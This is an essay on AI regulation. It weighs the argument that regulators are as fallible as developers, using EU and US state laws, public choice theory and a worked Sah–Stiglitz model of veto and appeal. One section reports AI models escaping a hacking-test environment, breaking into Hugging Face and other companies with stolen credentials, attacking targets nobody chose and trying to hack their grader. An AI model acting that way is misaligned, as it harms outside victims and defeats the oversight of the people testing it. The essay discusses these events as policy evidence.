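# Does regulation only move power from one set of fallible people to another?

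## What an AI regulator can do, and the ways it can fail

AI regulation is the set of legal rules that governments impose on companies that build and sell artificial intelligence. A regulator is a government office, or a private body that the government licenses, with legal authority to set, apply or enforce those rules. Much of the current argument concerns how frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, decide whether to release each new model. A release gives a more useful tool to customers, but also to anyone who wants help breaking into a hospital's computers or making a weapon.

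Without a regulator, the developer alone decides whether to release a model. Its staff test the model for dangerous abilities, its managers compare the results with a safety policy the company wrote itself, and its executives, who also have investors to satisfy and rivals to beat, approve or refuse the release. Outsiders can help with the testing while the developer keeps the final decision, as Anthropic did with its model Fable 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes how the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and several private groups joined the company's teams in attacking the model's safeguards before launch, for thousands of hours in total.

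A regulator with the right powers can overrule a company's decision to release a model. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that on 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to restrict Anthropic's recently released Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5. The order barred all foreign nationals from both models, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, and the company switched the models off for every customer to be sure of complying. The department lifted the restrictions about three weeks later, according to DW.

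A common objection to AI safety rules is that government officials have gaps in their knowledge and interests of their own, just as company executives do, so giving officials the decision changes who has power without making anyone safer. The strength of this objection depends a good deal on what a regulator can do and how it tends to fail.

### Five powers

An AI regulator may hold any of five fairly separate powers: to demand information, to inspect, to set standards, to fine and to block. Three laws, which are at different stages as of December 2026, show the range of these powers.

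The European Union's AI Act is the furthest along. It puts duties on companies that offer general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of tasks and include those behind chatbots. The European Commission, the EU's executive, has had the power to enforce these duties through its AI Office since 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* gives 2 December 2027 as the new starting date for the act's rules on high-risk AI systems.

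The other two are American state laws. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) followed on 6 July. It made Illinois the third state, after California and New York, to put safety and reporting duties on large AI developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Under the Illinois law, large developers must file a disclosure statement from 1 January 2027, and they must publish a safety framework and hire an auditor from 1 January 2028. The law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its heaviest duties fall on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue.

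Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the Commission can make a provider hand over documents that show whether it is complying. Each request must state its legal basis, its purpose, the information required, the deadline and the possible fines. The first requests went out in late August 2026, on the 24th according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* or the 29th according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set, sent to developers of some of the most advanced models, covered safety and security. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. According to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, by late November the Commission had gone back to OpenAI and Anthropic to ask how many safety incidents they had had, where these had affected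 the EU and what the companies had changed afterwards.

Illinois requires AI developers to report safety information without being asked. A developer must report a critical safety incident, such as an injury caused by loss of control over a model, within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it happened, or within 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury. Large developers must also send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in using their models internally.

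This power is limited because the regulator mostly learns what the company has written down. Uuk reports on an open letter in which three civil society groups, along with several researchers and members of the European Parliament, complain that the most demanding European duties rest on providers' own declarations and say that the EU needs the capacity to check them.

**Inspecting** means looking at the model or the records directly. If a provider's answers are insufficient, the Commission can evaluate the model itself under Article 92. The Commission's AI Office prefers to start with informal "technical compliance dialogues", according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). The open letter to the EU's political leaders urges them to ensure that the Commission follows up its questions with the full range of further steps, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market.

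The Illinois General Assembly assigned inspections to private firms. From 2028, each large developer must hire an independent auditor every year, the first such requirement in any state. The auditor gets access to unredacted material, and the state gets a copy of the report with the sensitive parts removed. The auditor checks only whether the company has complied with the act, which includes following its own published safety framework, so a company could pass even if its model is dangerous in a way the framework overlooks.

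**Setting standards.** The standards depend on who writes the framework, and in Illinois the developer does. The act lists ten subjects that a framework must address, including the thresholds at which a model's abilities count as potentially catastrophic, but the developer chooses those thresholds. It can change them later if it publishes the new version of the framework and a justification within 30 days. Once a framework is in place, though, breaking it is an offence that the state can punish.

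New York has gone further towards letting officials write rules. The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes a new office with rulemaking authority within the state's Department of Financial Services. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the department's authority to make and enforce rules as broad. The rules that the office makes after the law takes effect will therefore partly determine how demanding the New York regime is.

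**Fining.** The European Commission can fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, and The Next Web reports that refusing an information request is enough to incur a fine. Illinois caps its main penalty at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. New York's caps are the same, according to the legislative tracker BillTrack50. For a developer with $10 billion in annual turnover, the European maximum is $300 million, a hundred times the Illinois cap for a repeat violation.

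**Blocking a model** from the market is the rarest power. In serious cases the EU's AI Office can make a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Illinois act bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement, but the statement contains only names, addresses, owners and contact details. The act's rules for developers don't let an official reject a model because it is unsafe, and the specific penalty for operating without a statement is $1,000 a day plus any unpaid fees. New York's filing rule works in much the same way, according to the bill-summary site PolicyRisk. Of the three regimes, then, only the European one lets a regulator overrule a developer's decision to release a model.

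### Federal law in the United States

The United States has no comprehensive federal AI statute, and *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) presents the state laws as filling that gap. The federal executive has put more effort into restraining the states than into regulating developers. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) lists a December 2025 executive order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, a March 2026 White House legislative framework, and a policy statement that the Federal Trade Commission proposed in July. None of these is a statute, and the accord that six technology chiefs signed with President Trump in September is voluntary.

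The main bill in the House of Representatives is the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced on 23 July. As introduced, it would bar states from imposing new obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, which make up most of what the state laws cover. Trahan has since outlined a version that would let stricter state laws stand, but its full text was not yet out in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026), and the new Congress sits in January 2027. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) found no clear consensus on which ideas could make it into a final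 law.

In the United States, developers currently decide whether to release a model, unless federal officials use a law that Congress wrote for another purpose, as they did with the June export-control order. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) write in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* that in the same period the White House reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit the release of its next model, and that both restrictions ended within weeks through informal negotiations. Federal officials can therefore block a release in practice, but no statute specifies when they should do so or what evidence they need.

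### Error and self-interest

Fallible people can go wrong through error or self-interest. Error means bad judgement or missing knowledge, and self-interest means serving oneself instead of the task. Suppose an examiner at a regulator is testing whether a new model can write working attack software. The dangerous model would stay on sale if she ran the wrong test and missed the ability, or if she found it but kept quiet because she hoped the developer would hire her next year.

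The remedies for error and self-interest have little in common. Examiners make fewer errors when they know more, which can come from better tests, deeper access, more and better staff, or a second opinion. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which judged the office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. With more staff, a colleague might well notice that an examiner ran the wrong test. But better tests wouldn't give an examiner who hopes for a job at the company a reason to report what she finds. Limits on later employment, bans on holding shares, publication of findings or punishment would change what she stands to gain or lose, though they wouldn't help an honest examiner who doesn't understand the model.

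The Illinois General Assembly's rules for auditors address both error and self-interest. To reduce error, they require an auditor to have demonstrated competence, including experience working with people who have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. To limit self-interest, they bar the auditor and developer from having a financial interest in each other, and they bar fees that depend on the result. This second protection is only partial, because the developer still chooses the auditor, and an auditor who wants next year's contract has a reason to be lenient.

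Remedies for a regulator's errors can also conflict with remedies for its self-interest. Many of the people who understand frontier models best work for frontier developers or used to. A regulator that hires them will probably make fewer errors, but more of its staff will have friends, and perhaps future employers, at the companies it regulates. If it refuses to hire anyone with such ties, it guards against self-interest but has less expertise.

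All of this applies to developers as well. A company can misread its own test results, or release a model it has concerns about because a competitor has just released one. How far officials resemble company executives in this respect is more contentious. Public choice, an approach to studying politics, assumes that officials and voters pursue their own interests as people in markets do.

Outsiders often cannot tell which kind of failure occurred, or whether there was one at all. The June letter to Anthropic gave no specific details of the government's concern. The company called the order a misunderstanding, in effect accusing the government of error. But the letter is equally consistent with officials having good evidence they preferred not to write down, or a motive unrelated to safety.

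### Discretion, vetoes and the two wrong answers

Discretion is the freedom a rule leaves an official to decide a case. The AI Office can have a model recalled in serious cases, and its officials judge which cases are serious. The Illinois computing threshold leaves almost no discretion, because a training run either used more than 10²⁶ operations or it didn't. That makes it hard for an official to use the threshold to favor a friend, but it also means that no official can apply the act to a dangerous model trained with less computing power. Discretion lets a competent official deal with cases that nobody foresaw when the rule was written, but it gives an incompetent or dishonest official the same freedom.

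A regulator with only a veto could keep a new model off the market, but could not make a company release a model or tell it how to build its next one. The AI Office has somewhat more than a veto, since it can also require a provider to take corrective measures.

Anyone who decides on releases can make two kinds of mistake. A false approval lets through something dangerous, as when a regulator clears a model that then helps a customer make a pathogen. A false refusal blocks something safe, as when a regulator holds back a model that adds no danger beyond that of models already on sale. Anthropic in effect accuses the Commerce Department of a false refusal. It says that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could already do what the government's evidence showed Fable 5 doing. The company had an obvious interest in saying so. The department later relented, but this doesn't prove the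 claim either, because the restrictions ended through negotiation and not a published finding.

A regulator can block a safe model or allow a dangerous one, and without better evidence it can usually make one of these mistakes less often only by making the other more often. If it blocks a model whenever anyone finds a way around part of the safeguards, few dangerous models will get through. But Anthropic suspects that no developer can currently make its safeguards perfectly resistant, and it argues that applying this standard to the whole industry would essentially halt new releases. If the regulator waits for proof of serious harm before blocking a model, it won't delay safe models, but it will allow some dangerous ones.

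## The objection, premise by premise

People who say that regulation only moves power between fallible people seldom spell out every step of the argument. The full argument is roughly as follows.

1. The people who run frontier developers are fallible. They make errors, and they look after their own interests.
2. Regulators are human, so they are fallible too.
3. Regulation moves decisions about AI from developers to regulators.
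4. Moving a decision from one fallible person to another does not make it safer.
5. So regulation does not make AI safer.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject at least one premise. This argument is the "no gain" version of the objection. Its supporters can admit that developers will sometimes release dangerous models, since they claim only that officials would do about as badly. They can still oppose regulation because inspections and delays cost money.

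The "makes it worse" version reaches the stronger conclusion that regulation leaves people in more danger than before. Its supporters add three claims about the state. Unlike a company, which can only make people an offer, a government can compel them. A regulator has no competitor to take over its work when it does badly. And the losses from officials' errors fall mostly on other people.

The two versions of the objection conflict. In the "no gain" version, it makes no difference which fallible person decides, but in the "makes it worse" version it makes a big difference, because officials have worse incentives than executives. Anyone who accepts the second version has given up the premise that moving a decision between fallible people doesn't make it safer. If worse incentives make a decision more dangerous, moving it to someone with better incentives should make it safer.

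### Public choice and the ideal government

The claim that officials have the same motives as everyone else comes mostly from public choice theory. James Buchanan, who won the 1986 Nobel Prize in economics, summarized the approach in a 1979 lecture, "Politics without Romance". Economists had by then developed a detailed theory of market failure, which covers cases such as pollution, where people trading in their own interest harm others who have no say. Many assumed that a government would correct the failure, which Buchanan thought romantic. He wanted economists to treat officials and voters as people with their own goals, so that they would have a theory of government failure alongside the theory of market failure.

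Geoffrey Brennan and Buchanan defended the assumption behind this in *The Reason of Rules* (1985). They argued that because the same people run companies, vote and hold office, a theorist should assume the same motives in politics as in markets unless there is a good reason not to. This supports the premise that regulators are fallible, but it is a rule for building models, and we can learn little from it about any actual agency. Buchanan and Gordon Tullock had already conceded in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962) that people don't always act from self-interest, and that their model explains only part of what people do in politics.

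Like James Madison when he defended the US Constitution, Brennan and Buchanan wanted rules that would give tolerable results even if the people in office were selfish. That project only makes sense if people with the same motives behave differently under different rules. For example, an executive at a frontier developer probably owns shares in it, but a law can forbid a government examiner to own any. So public choice is good support for the premise that regulators are fallible, but it counts against the premise that moving a decision from one fallible person to another can't make it safer.

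In "Information and Efficiency: Another Viewpoint" (1969), the economist Harold Demsetz argued that the useful comparison is between real institutions. He criticized what he called the nirvana approach, in which an economist compares a real market with an ideal arrangement, finds that the market falls short, and concludes that the government should step in. Kenneth Arrow had argued that private companies would invest too little in research, and that government or some other body not run for profit should therefore pay for more of it. Demsetz replied that Arrow hadn't shown that a real government would do better.

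Someone who wants an AI regulator therefore can't just point to developers' dangerous releases. They also have to show that the regulator a government would actually set up would do better. But Demsetz's point applies equally to people who oppose regulation. A critic who concludes from the failures of real regulators that developers should decide alone has compared a real regulator with an ideal company.

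### Replies to Amodei

The argument came up again in late 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive asked for more regulation of his own industry. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed five principles for American legislation. They include embedded evaluators, outside examiners who work inside a company with nearly the same access as an employee. The government could also block models it judged unsafe, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, and developers might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help build its successor.

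Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video startup Argil, called Amodei's essay the smartest version of a very dangerous idea. The website Freedom Bunker reports that he argued the regulator would be the plan's single point of failure. He said Amodei had spent pages on aligning AI, or getting AI systems to act as people intend, and none on aligning the officials who would hold a kill switch over it. He also expected that rules aimed only at companies with large legal teams would let those companies write the rules and keep others out. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, made a similar charge in August, according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026).

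Le Pogam is right that a plan for regulation should explain what keeps the regulator honest. But a regulator with a veto is a "single point of failure", as he calls it, only when it wrongly refuses a model, because nobody else can then release it. If it wrongly approves a model, the developer has still run its own tests and can still hold the model back. Without a regulator, only the developer's judgement protects the public from a dangerous model, so the phrase describes the developer better.

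Other critics focus on Amodei's motives. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) starts from the principle that even kind people are self-interested at some level, and alleges that his plan would put AI development in the hands of auditors with financial or personal ties to Anthropic. If this is true, it would be a reason to distrust the auditors, but also to distrust Amodei, who decides what Anthropic releases if no regulator does. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, shares much of the suspicion but wants the opposite policy. Responding to an earlier essay in which Amodei called for a slower pace, he accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine but thinks it comes second to his commercial ambitions. He therefore wants the government to enforce the rules and doesn't want the industry to shape them.

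### How regulation could raise risk

Some critics describe in more detail how a regulator could make AI more dangerous. One is the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn, who posted *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk* on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk. The essay is a few years old, treats 2025 as the future, and consists of four short pieces of fiction, two of them about an imaginary American AI safety agency.

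In one story, an engineer named Alice worries about abilities in a new model that her team hasn't fully explored. Her manager orders her to work instead on the agency's complaint that the model is slightly worse at recognizing people with facial tattoos or heavy piercings. Everyone involved knows the rules are out of date, but the company can't launch without approval. In another story, the agency refuses computing power to a team that wants to study how models work internally, but approves large requests from defense contractors, whose applications fit its forms and who have long-standing relationships with the government.

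The other two stories concern the wider effects of strict rules. In one, the United States all but bans AI research after a frightening film, and the work moves to China, India and other countries. A few years later the danger returns in countries where the United States has less influence. In the other, a law requires a license for models trained with a lot of computing power. The requirement wipes out useful models that anyone could download, and customers have to buy from the few large companies that remain.

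These stories are useful for the mechanisms they describe, but they aren't evidence of how often such things happen. 1a3orn calls them archetypes more than predictions, and some of them couldn't both come true, though the author strongly expects more than one of the dynamics if heavy regulation passes. In Alice's story, nobody takes a bribe or even behaves very badly. The agency makes AI more dangerous because its rules keep the company's limited safety staff busy with the wrong problem.

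Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, has a similar worry about the AI Kill Switch Act, a July 2026 bill that would let the secretary of Homeland Security order a company to limit or disable an AI system. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), he said companies might do just enough to satisfy the government's requirements and stop competing on safety, leaving "a sort of false baseline of safety."

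I think this is the best argument for the "makes it worse" version, because it applies even to a regulator that can only say no.

A veto could increase the number of dangerous releases if the developer responds to it by checking its models less carefully.

### Evidence that developers err

Events in 2026 leave little doubt that developers are fallible. In July, experimental OpenAI models left the environment where the company was testing their hacking abilities and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for hosting and sharing AI models. They used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability on Hugging Face's servers, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. The models worked as a swarm of agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves. According to Freedom Bunker, Amodei wrote in his September essay that the swarm attacked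 targets nobody had asked it to attack and tried to hack the system grading it.

Hugging Face, the victim, detected the intrusion about a week before OpenAI announced that its models were responsible. Other companies made similar mistakes. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that its Claude models had hacked three organizations. Meta's Muse model hacked another company after gaining internet access, which Meta attributed to a misconfiguration during an outside firm's cybersecurity testing. In September, Google reported that Gemini had broken into three companies in May. According to KTVU, Google disclosed this only after an inquiry from the Wall Street Journal. The delay is consistent with Google protecting its reputation, though it could have other explanations.

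The break-in at Hugging Face is much better evidence that developers make mistakes than that a regulator would have prevented this one. It happened during testing, before any release, so an official who could only veto releases could not have stopped it. A regulator would have needed some authority over how companies test and use models internally, which Amodei's proposal includes.

There is also little reason to doubt that regulators are fallible. In a June 2026 essay, Amodei himself grants that regulators often lack the information to make the right decisions about complicated economic tradeoffs, a point he calls Hayekian, after the economist Friedrich Hayek. Officials may do somewhat better on narrower questions, such as whether a model can write working attack software, which an examiner with enough access and skill can test.

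### Power transferred, divided and created

The premise that regulation moves decisions from developers to regulators is true of only some regulation. A law can also divide a decision between a company and an official, or create a power that nobody had before.

California may soon transfer a decision from AI companies to officials. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) reports that in November 2026 a panel of experts recommended that the state consider having officials assign auditors to AI companies, instead of letting the companies hire their own. Amodei's waiting period would also transfer a decision. Anthropic currently imposes a 14-day wait on itself before a new frontier model can help with research on future models, and under his proposal Congress would set the minimum wait for every developer.

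A law divides power between developers and officials when a decision needs both to agree, as a model's release would if officials could veto it. This adds a second fallible judge to the first, and it helps less the more often both misjudge the same models.

Shutdown orders are the clearest case of regulation creating power rather than moving it. A developer can switch off its own model, but Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, found that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully and quickly cut the electricity to an AI system that had escaped its operator's control. They would probably have to go through the courts, and backup generators might keep the system running anyway. The AI Kill Switch Act would give the federal government a new power to order a shutdown, with fines of up to $20 million a day for disobeying an emergency order. The California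 panel recommended giving state officials a similar power to use when a company refuses to contain a dangerous system.

The "makes it worse" version is most persuasive here. A government with the power to order a shutdown could use it against a company it disliked, which it couldn't do if the power didn't exist. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, warns that it remains dangerously unclear who would use a shutdown switch, what it would turn off and when its use would be justified. But without that power, nobody could order a shutdown in an emergency.

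Much of current AI law does not change who decides whether to release a model. The Illinois and New York laws leave that decision with the developer, so "merely redistributes power" describes them poorly, though they may have other faults.

Without a regulator, the heads of the companies hold the power. Anthropic alone chose to delay training its next model by at least six weeks, and it alone will decide in January whether to wait longer. Karpf doubts that private monitors can do much to change this. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf points out that banks admit supervisors because the government requires them to.

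### Equal fallibility is not enough

Even if developers and regulators are wrong equally often, moving a decision from one to the other could still make it safer, because they may have different incentives, know different things and make different mistakes.

The choice of auditor shows how much incentives can matter. Rif Saurous, who works at METR, a nonprofit that audits AI models, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies so that the companies keep working with them. If a state official assigned the auditors instead, much of that pressure would go away, even if the official was no wiser or more honest than the executive who chooses them now. The official might still choose badly or favor a friend.

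The incentives of developers and regulators also push in different directions. A developer earns money from a release and loses ground to rivals when it holds a model back, which pushes it towards false approvals. According to Freedom Bunker, Amodei has claimed that Anthropic likely gave up a significant part of a several-month lead by withholding its Mythos models. An examiner at a regulator has no such lead to lose. She may instead fear blame for approving a model that later does harm, which would push her towards false refusals.

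In most respects the developer knows more than a regulator, because it built the model and has all the test results. But a regulator can know more about the industry as a whole. If Google had noticed its May break-ins at the time and had been required to report them promptly, a regulator could have warned OpenAI about leaky test environments well before July. Google's rivals had no comparable way to find out.

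A defender of the objection could fall back on the weaker claim that, without evidence about a particular regulator, there is no reason to expect it to do better than the developer. That is reasonable for decisions that a law simply transfers, and Demsetz would have asked for the same evidence. But the objection concludes that regulation does not make AI safer, and the weaker claim implies only that nobody can know whether it does until they have looked at how real regulators behave.

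### Compulsion, competition and cost

The three extra claims in the "makes it worse" version are each partly true. Compulsion makes a regulator's false refusals more harmful. If one developer wrongly holds back a useful model, customers can try a competitor, but they can't if a regulator wrongly blocks every model of that kind. The claim that companies, by contrast, only make offers is less convincing. It holds for a company's customers, but Hugging Face never agreed to take part in OpenAI's test, and outsiders in that position can't protect themselves by taking their business elsewhere.

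In a competitive market, companies lose business over failings that their customers notice and care about. But a customer who wants a capable model may not be harmed when someone else uses the same model to attack a hospital. Competition can also make developers hurry. Amodei writes that a commercial race to the bottom is very real, although he believes that companies also copy one another's good safety practices to attract staff and customers. Governments face some competition too. In 1a3orn's story about the American ban, researchers leave for other countries, which a government has some reason to avoid.

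Officials do suffer few of the consequences of their errors, but so do developers when the harm falls on outsiders. Hugging Face, for example, had to deal with an intrusion that OpenAI's mistake caused. Courts can make a developer pay for some of this harm afterwards, but a large enough catastrophe would cost far more than the company could pay.

The remaining question is when adding a regulator lowers expected harm, the sum of each possible outcome's harm multiplied by its probability. A regulator lowers that total by stopping dangerous models or making developers more careful. It raises the total by blocking useful, safe models, drawing safety staff away from more serious dangers, or misusing a power that nobody held before. Whether the reductions outweigh the increases depends on the regulator and on what developers would have done without it.

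## When a second fallible judge reduces error

A regulator with a veto shares the release decision with the developer instead of taking it over. Economists have a fairly simple theory of how sharing a decision this way between two fallible judges affects errors. Raaj Kumar Sah and Joseph Stiglitz set out its basic form in *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (1985).

### Second hurdles and second chances

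Sah and Stiglitz imagine an organization that must accept or reject a stream of projects, some good and some bad. A judge accepts a given project with probability p. The judge has some skill, so p is higher for good projects than for bad ones, but it is below 1 for good projects and above 0 for bad ones. Two equally skilled judges look at the projects separately and tell each other only yes or no.

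In what Sah and Stiglitz call a hierarchy, a project needs both judges' approval, so it passes with probability p × p, or p². In a polyarchy, either judge can approve it alone. It passes if the first judge says yes, which has probability p, or if the first says no and the second says yes, which has probability (1 − p) × p. These add up to 2p − p². If p is 0.5, a project has a 25% chance of passing in the hierarchy and 75% in the polyarchy.

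If two judges each independently approve a project with probability p, where p is between 0 and 1, both approve it with probability p², which is less than p, and at least one approves it with probability 2p − p², which is more than p. This applies to both good and bad projects. Requiring both judges to agree therefore produces fewer false approvals than one judge would, but more false refusals. Letting either judge approve produces more false approvals and fewer false refusals. Sah (1991), in *Fallibility in Human Organizations and Political Systems*, compares a hierarchy, where both must approve, to a second hurdle for a project, and a polyarchy, where either can approve, to a second chance.

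Sah and Stiglitz compare the two rules by looking at the projects on which the judges disagree, since the rules give the same answer on all the others. If those projects do more good than harm on average, one judge's approval should be enough, but if they do more harm, the organization should require both. Requiring a second approval is therefore more useful when bad projects are common, or when a bad project loses much more than a good one gains.

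In *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1984, final version 1986), Sah and Stiglitz judged the conditions that favor a polyarchy more plausible than those that favor a hierarchy. They had commercial projects in mind, and thought of a market as a polyarchy because one company can take up a good idea that another has turned down. But they mostly left out the effects of one organization's decisions on others, and noted in 1985 that such effects may strengthen the case for a hierarchy. A dangerous AI model mostly harms people outside the company that releases it, so their preference for markets doesn't easily apply to such models.

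### A worse regulator can still help

Suppose that developers propose to release 100 models, of which 10 are dangerous and 90 are safe. The developers' own checks pass 20% of the dangerous models and 90% of the safe ones. A regulator is slightly less accurate and would pass 30% of the dangerous models and 85% of the safe ones. These figures are invented to show how the rules work. Assume for now that the regulator's mistakes are independent of the developers', so that a dangerous model that passed its developer's checks is no more likely than any other dangerous model to pass the regulator's.

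| Who has to approve a release | Dangerous models released (of 10) | Safe models released (of 90) |
|---|---|---|
| Developer alone | 2 | 81 |
| Regulator alone | 3 | 76.5 |
| Both | 0.6 | 68.85 |
| Either | 4.4 | 88.65 |

If the regulator's judgement replaces the developer's, one additional dangerous model gets out and customers lose 4.5 safe ones, so the objection is right about this case.

If both must approve a release, the regulator reviews only the models that developers have already approved. It passes 30% of the 2 dangerous models that developers missed, so an average of 0.6 are released. A regulator that is worse than the developers in every respect therefore still prevents 70% of the dangerous releases that developers alone would have allowed.

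The regulator also blocks 12.15 safe models that developers would have released, or about 8.7 for each of the 1.4 dangerous releases it stops. Its veto is worth having if one dangerous release does more than about 8.7 times the harm of losing one safe release, before counting the cost of running the regulator. A model that helped someone make a pathogen would easily do that much harm, but one that made spam slightly more convincing might not, so the value of the veto depends heavily on what counts as dangerous.

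At other ratios of harm, other rules are better. If releasing a dangerous model did less than about 3.2 times the harm of blocking a safe one, it would be best to release any model that at least one judge approved. If it did more than about 115 times the harm, it would be best to release nothing, because even the models that both judges approved would do more harm than good on average.

The regulator's veto is useful only if the regulator is better than chance at telling dangerous models from safe ones. After the developers' checks, about 40 safe models remain for each dangerous one, and a regulator who refused models at random would block them in the same proportion. Random refusals would do more good than harm only if a dangerous release did more than about 40 times the harm of losing a safe one, and in that case blocking every model would be better still. Fallible officials can still make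 a veto useful, so its critics have to show that officials can hardly tell which of the approved models are dangerous, or that the other assumptions in the example fail for AI.

An AI industry with no regulator also resembles a polyarchy. Competition gives good ideas a second chance, but it also means that a dangerous ability reaches the public if any one developer releases it. Suppose five developers each train a model with the same dangerous ability, and each has a 20% chance of missing it. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one of them releases it is about 67%. A regulator who gave all five models the same verdict, with a 30% chance of being wrong, would reduce this to about 20%.

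### A right of appeal

Sah and Stiglitz also showed that organizations can reduce both kinds of mistake at once if they require more than one approval but give rejected projects another review. In theory, enough layers of judges would sort the projects perfectly if each judge were better than chance, but in practice the cost of the judges rises quickly with each layer and the improvement shrinks.

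A right of appeal is a modest version of this. Suppose that when the regulator refuses a model, the developer can take it to a second official, who is as accurate as the first and judges it independently. A dangerous model that reaches the regulator now has a 51% chance of getting through, and a safe one has an almost 98% chance. Of the original 100 proposals, about 1 dangerous model and 79 safe ones reach the public.

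Compared with leaving the decision to developers, a veto with an appeal blocks fewer than two safe models for each dangerous one it stops. The veto is therefore worthwhile if a dangerous release does more than about 1.9 times the harm of losing a safe one, compared with 8.7 times without the appeal. But the appeal lets some dangerous models back in, so a veto without one is better if a dangerous release does more than about 25 times the harm.

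Second chances probably matter most for unfamiliar ideas. Sah gives the example of a famous 1973 paper by Fischer Black and Myron Scholes on pricing financial assets, which two economics journals rejected before one of them reversed its decision and published it. He also points out that when photocopying became feasible, nearly all the big office equipment companies failed to see a market for it, and Xerox was the exception. He conjectures that judges are especially likely to reject very good projects when they have little experience with similar ones. Few projects are less familiar than frontier AI models, so a regulator may well refuse more than 15% of the safe ones.

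An appeal is less useful if the second official defers to the first. The same problem affects the veto itself.

### When both judges make the same mistakes

A regulator's mistakes are unlikely to be fully independent of a developer's. If both use the same test for hacking ability and the test is flawed, both will miss the same models. A regulator may also know little about a model beyond what the developer tells it, which is one route to regulatory capture. The Illinois auditors have a similar problem, since they work from the developer's safety framework.

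Even judges who never meet often make correlated errors. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) says that people who decide separately still tend to rely on similar information and process it in similar ways. When people decide one after another, early opinions can sway later ones and lock the group into a wrong answer. A regulator that reads the developer's conclusions before starting its own tests runs this risk. Sah cites experiments in which people who discussed data distorted their own interpretations to fit the group's, even when they had nothing to gain.

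Suppose the regulator copies the developer's verdict in half the cases and judges independently in the rest. Every dangerous model the developer missed in the copied half gets through, and a total of 1.3 dangerous models reach the public, compared with 0.6 under full independence and 2 with no regulator. If the regulator always copies, the number returns to 2, although the public is still paying for the regulator.

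Copying also halves the number of safe models the regulator blocks, from about 12 to about 6, so the regulator still blocks 8.7 safe models for each dangerous release it stops. But the total benefit is halved, while the regulator's salaries and offices cost the same.

The result is worse if the two judges share mistakes mainly about dangerous models. This could easily happen, because a well-hidden dangerous ability is hard for both to find. If the regulator copies the developer's verdict on half of the dangerous models but judges all the safe ones independently, it stops only 0.7 dangerous releases and still blocks 12.15 safe ones. The veto is then worth having only if a dangerous release does more than about 17 times as much harm as blocking a safe one.

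Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, extended Sah and Stiglitz's theory to judges whose errors are correlated. They proved that a rule requiring everyone's approval lets through more bad projects with such judges than with independent ones. As the correlation becomes nearly perfect, a committee of any fixed size does no better than one member.

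They then measured how strongly errors were correlated across 174,384 votes from 28 language models. The models judged whether claims were true, whether mathematical solutions and computer programs were correct, and whether answers to questions repeated popular misconceptions. On a scale where 0 means unrelated errors and 1 means identical ones, repeated votes by the same model typically scored about 1, and a majority of three such votes was barely more accurate than a single vote. Pairs of models from different families still averaged about 0.6. These figures come from AI systems answering short test questions, so they can't be applied directly to a company and a government agency. But the 0.6 average suggests that judges can share many mistakes even when different organizations built them.

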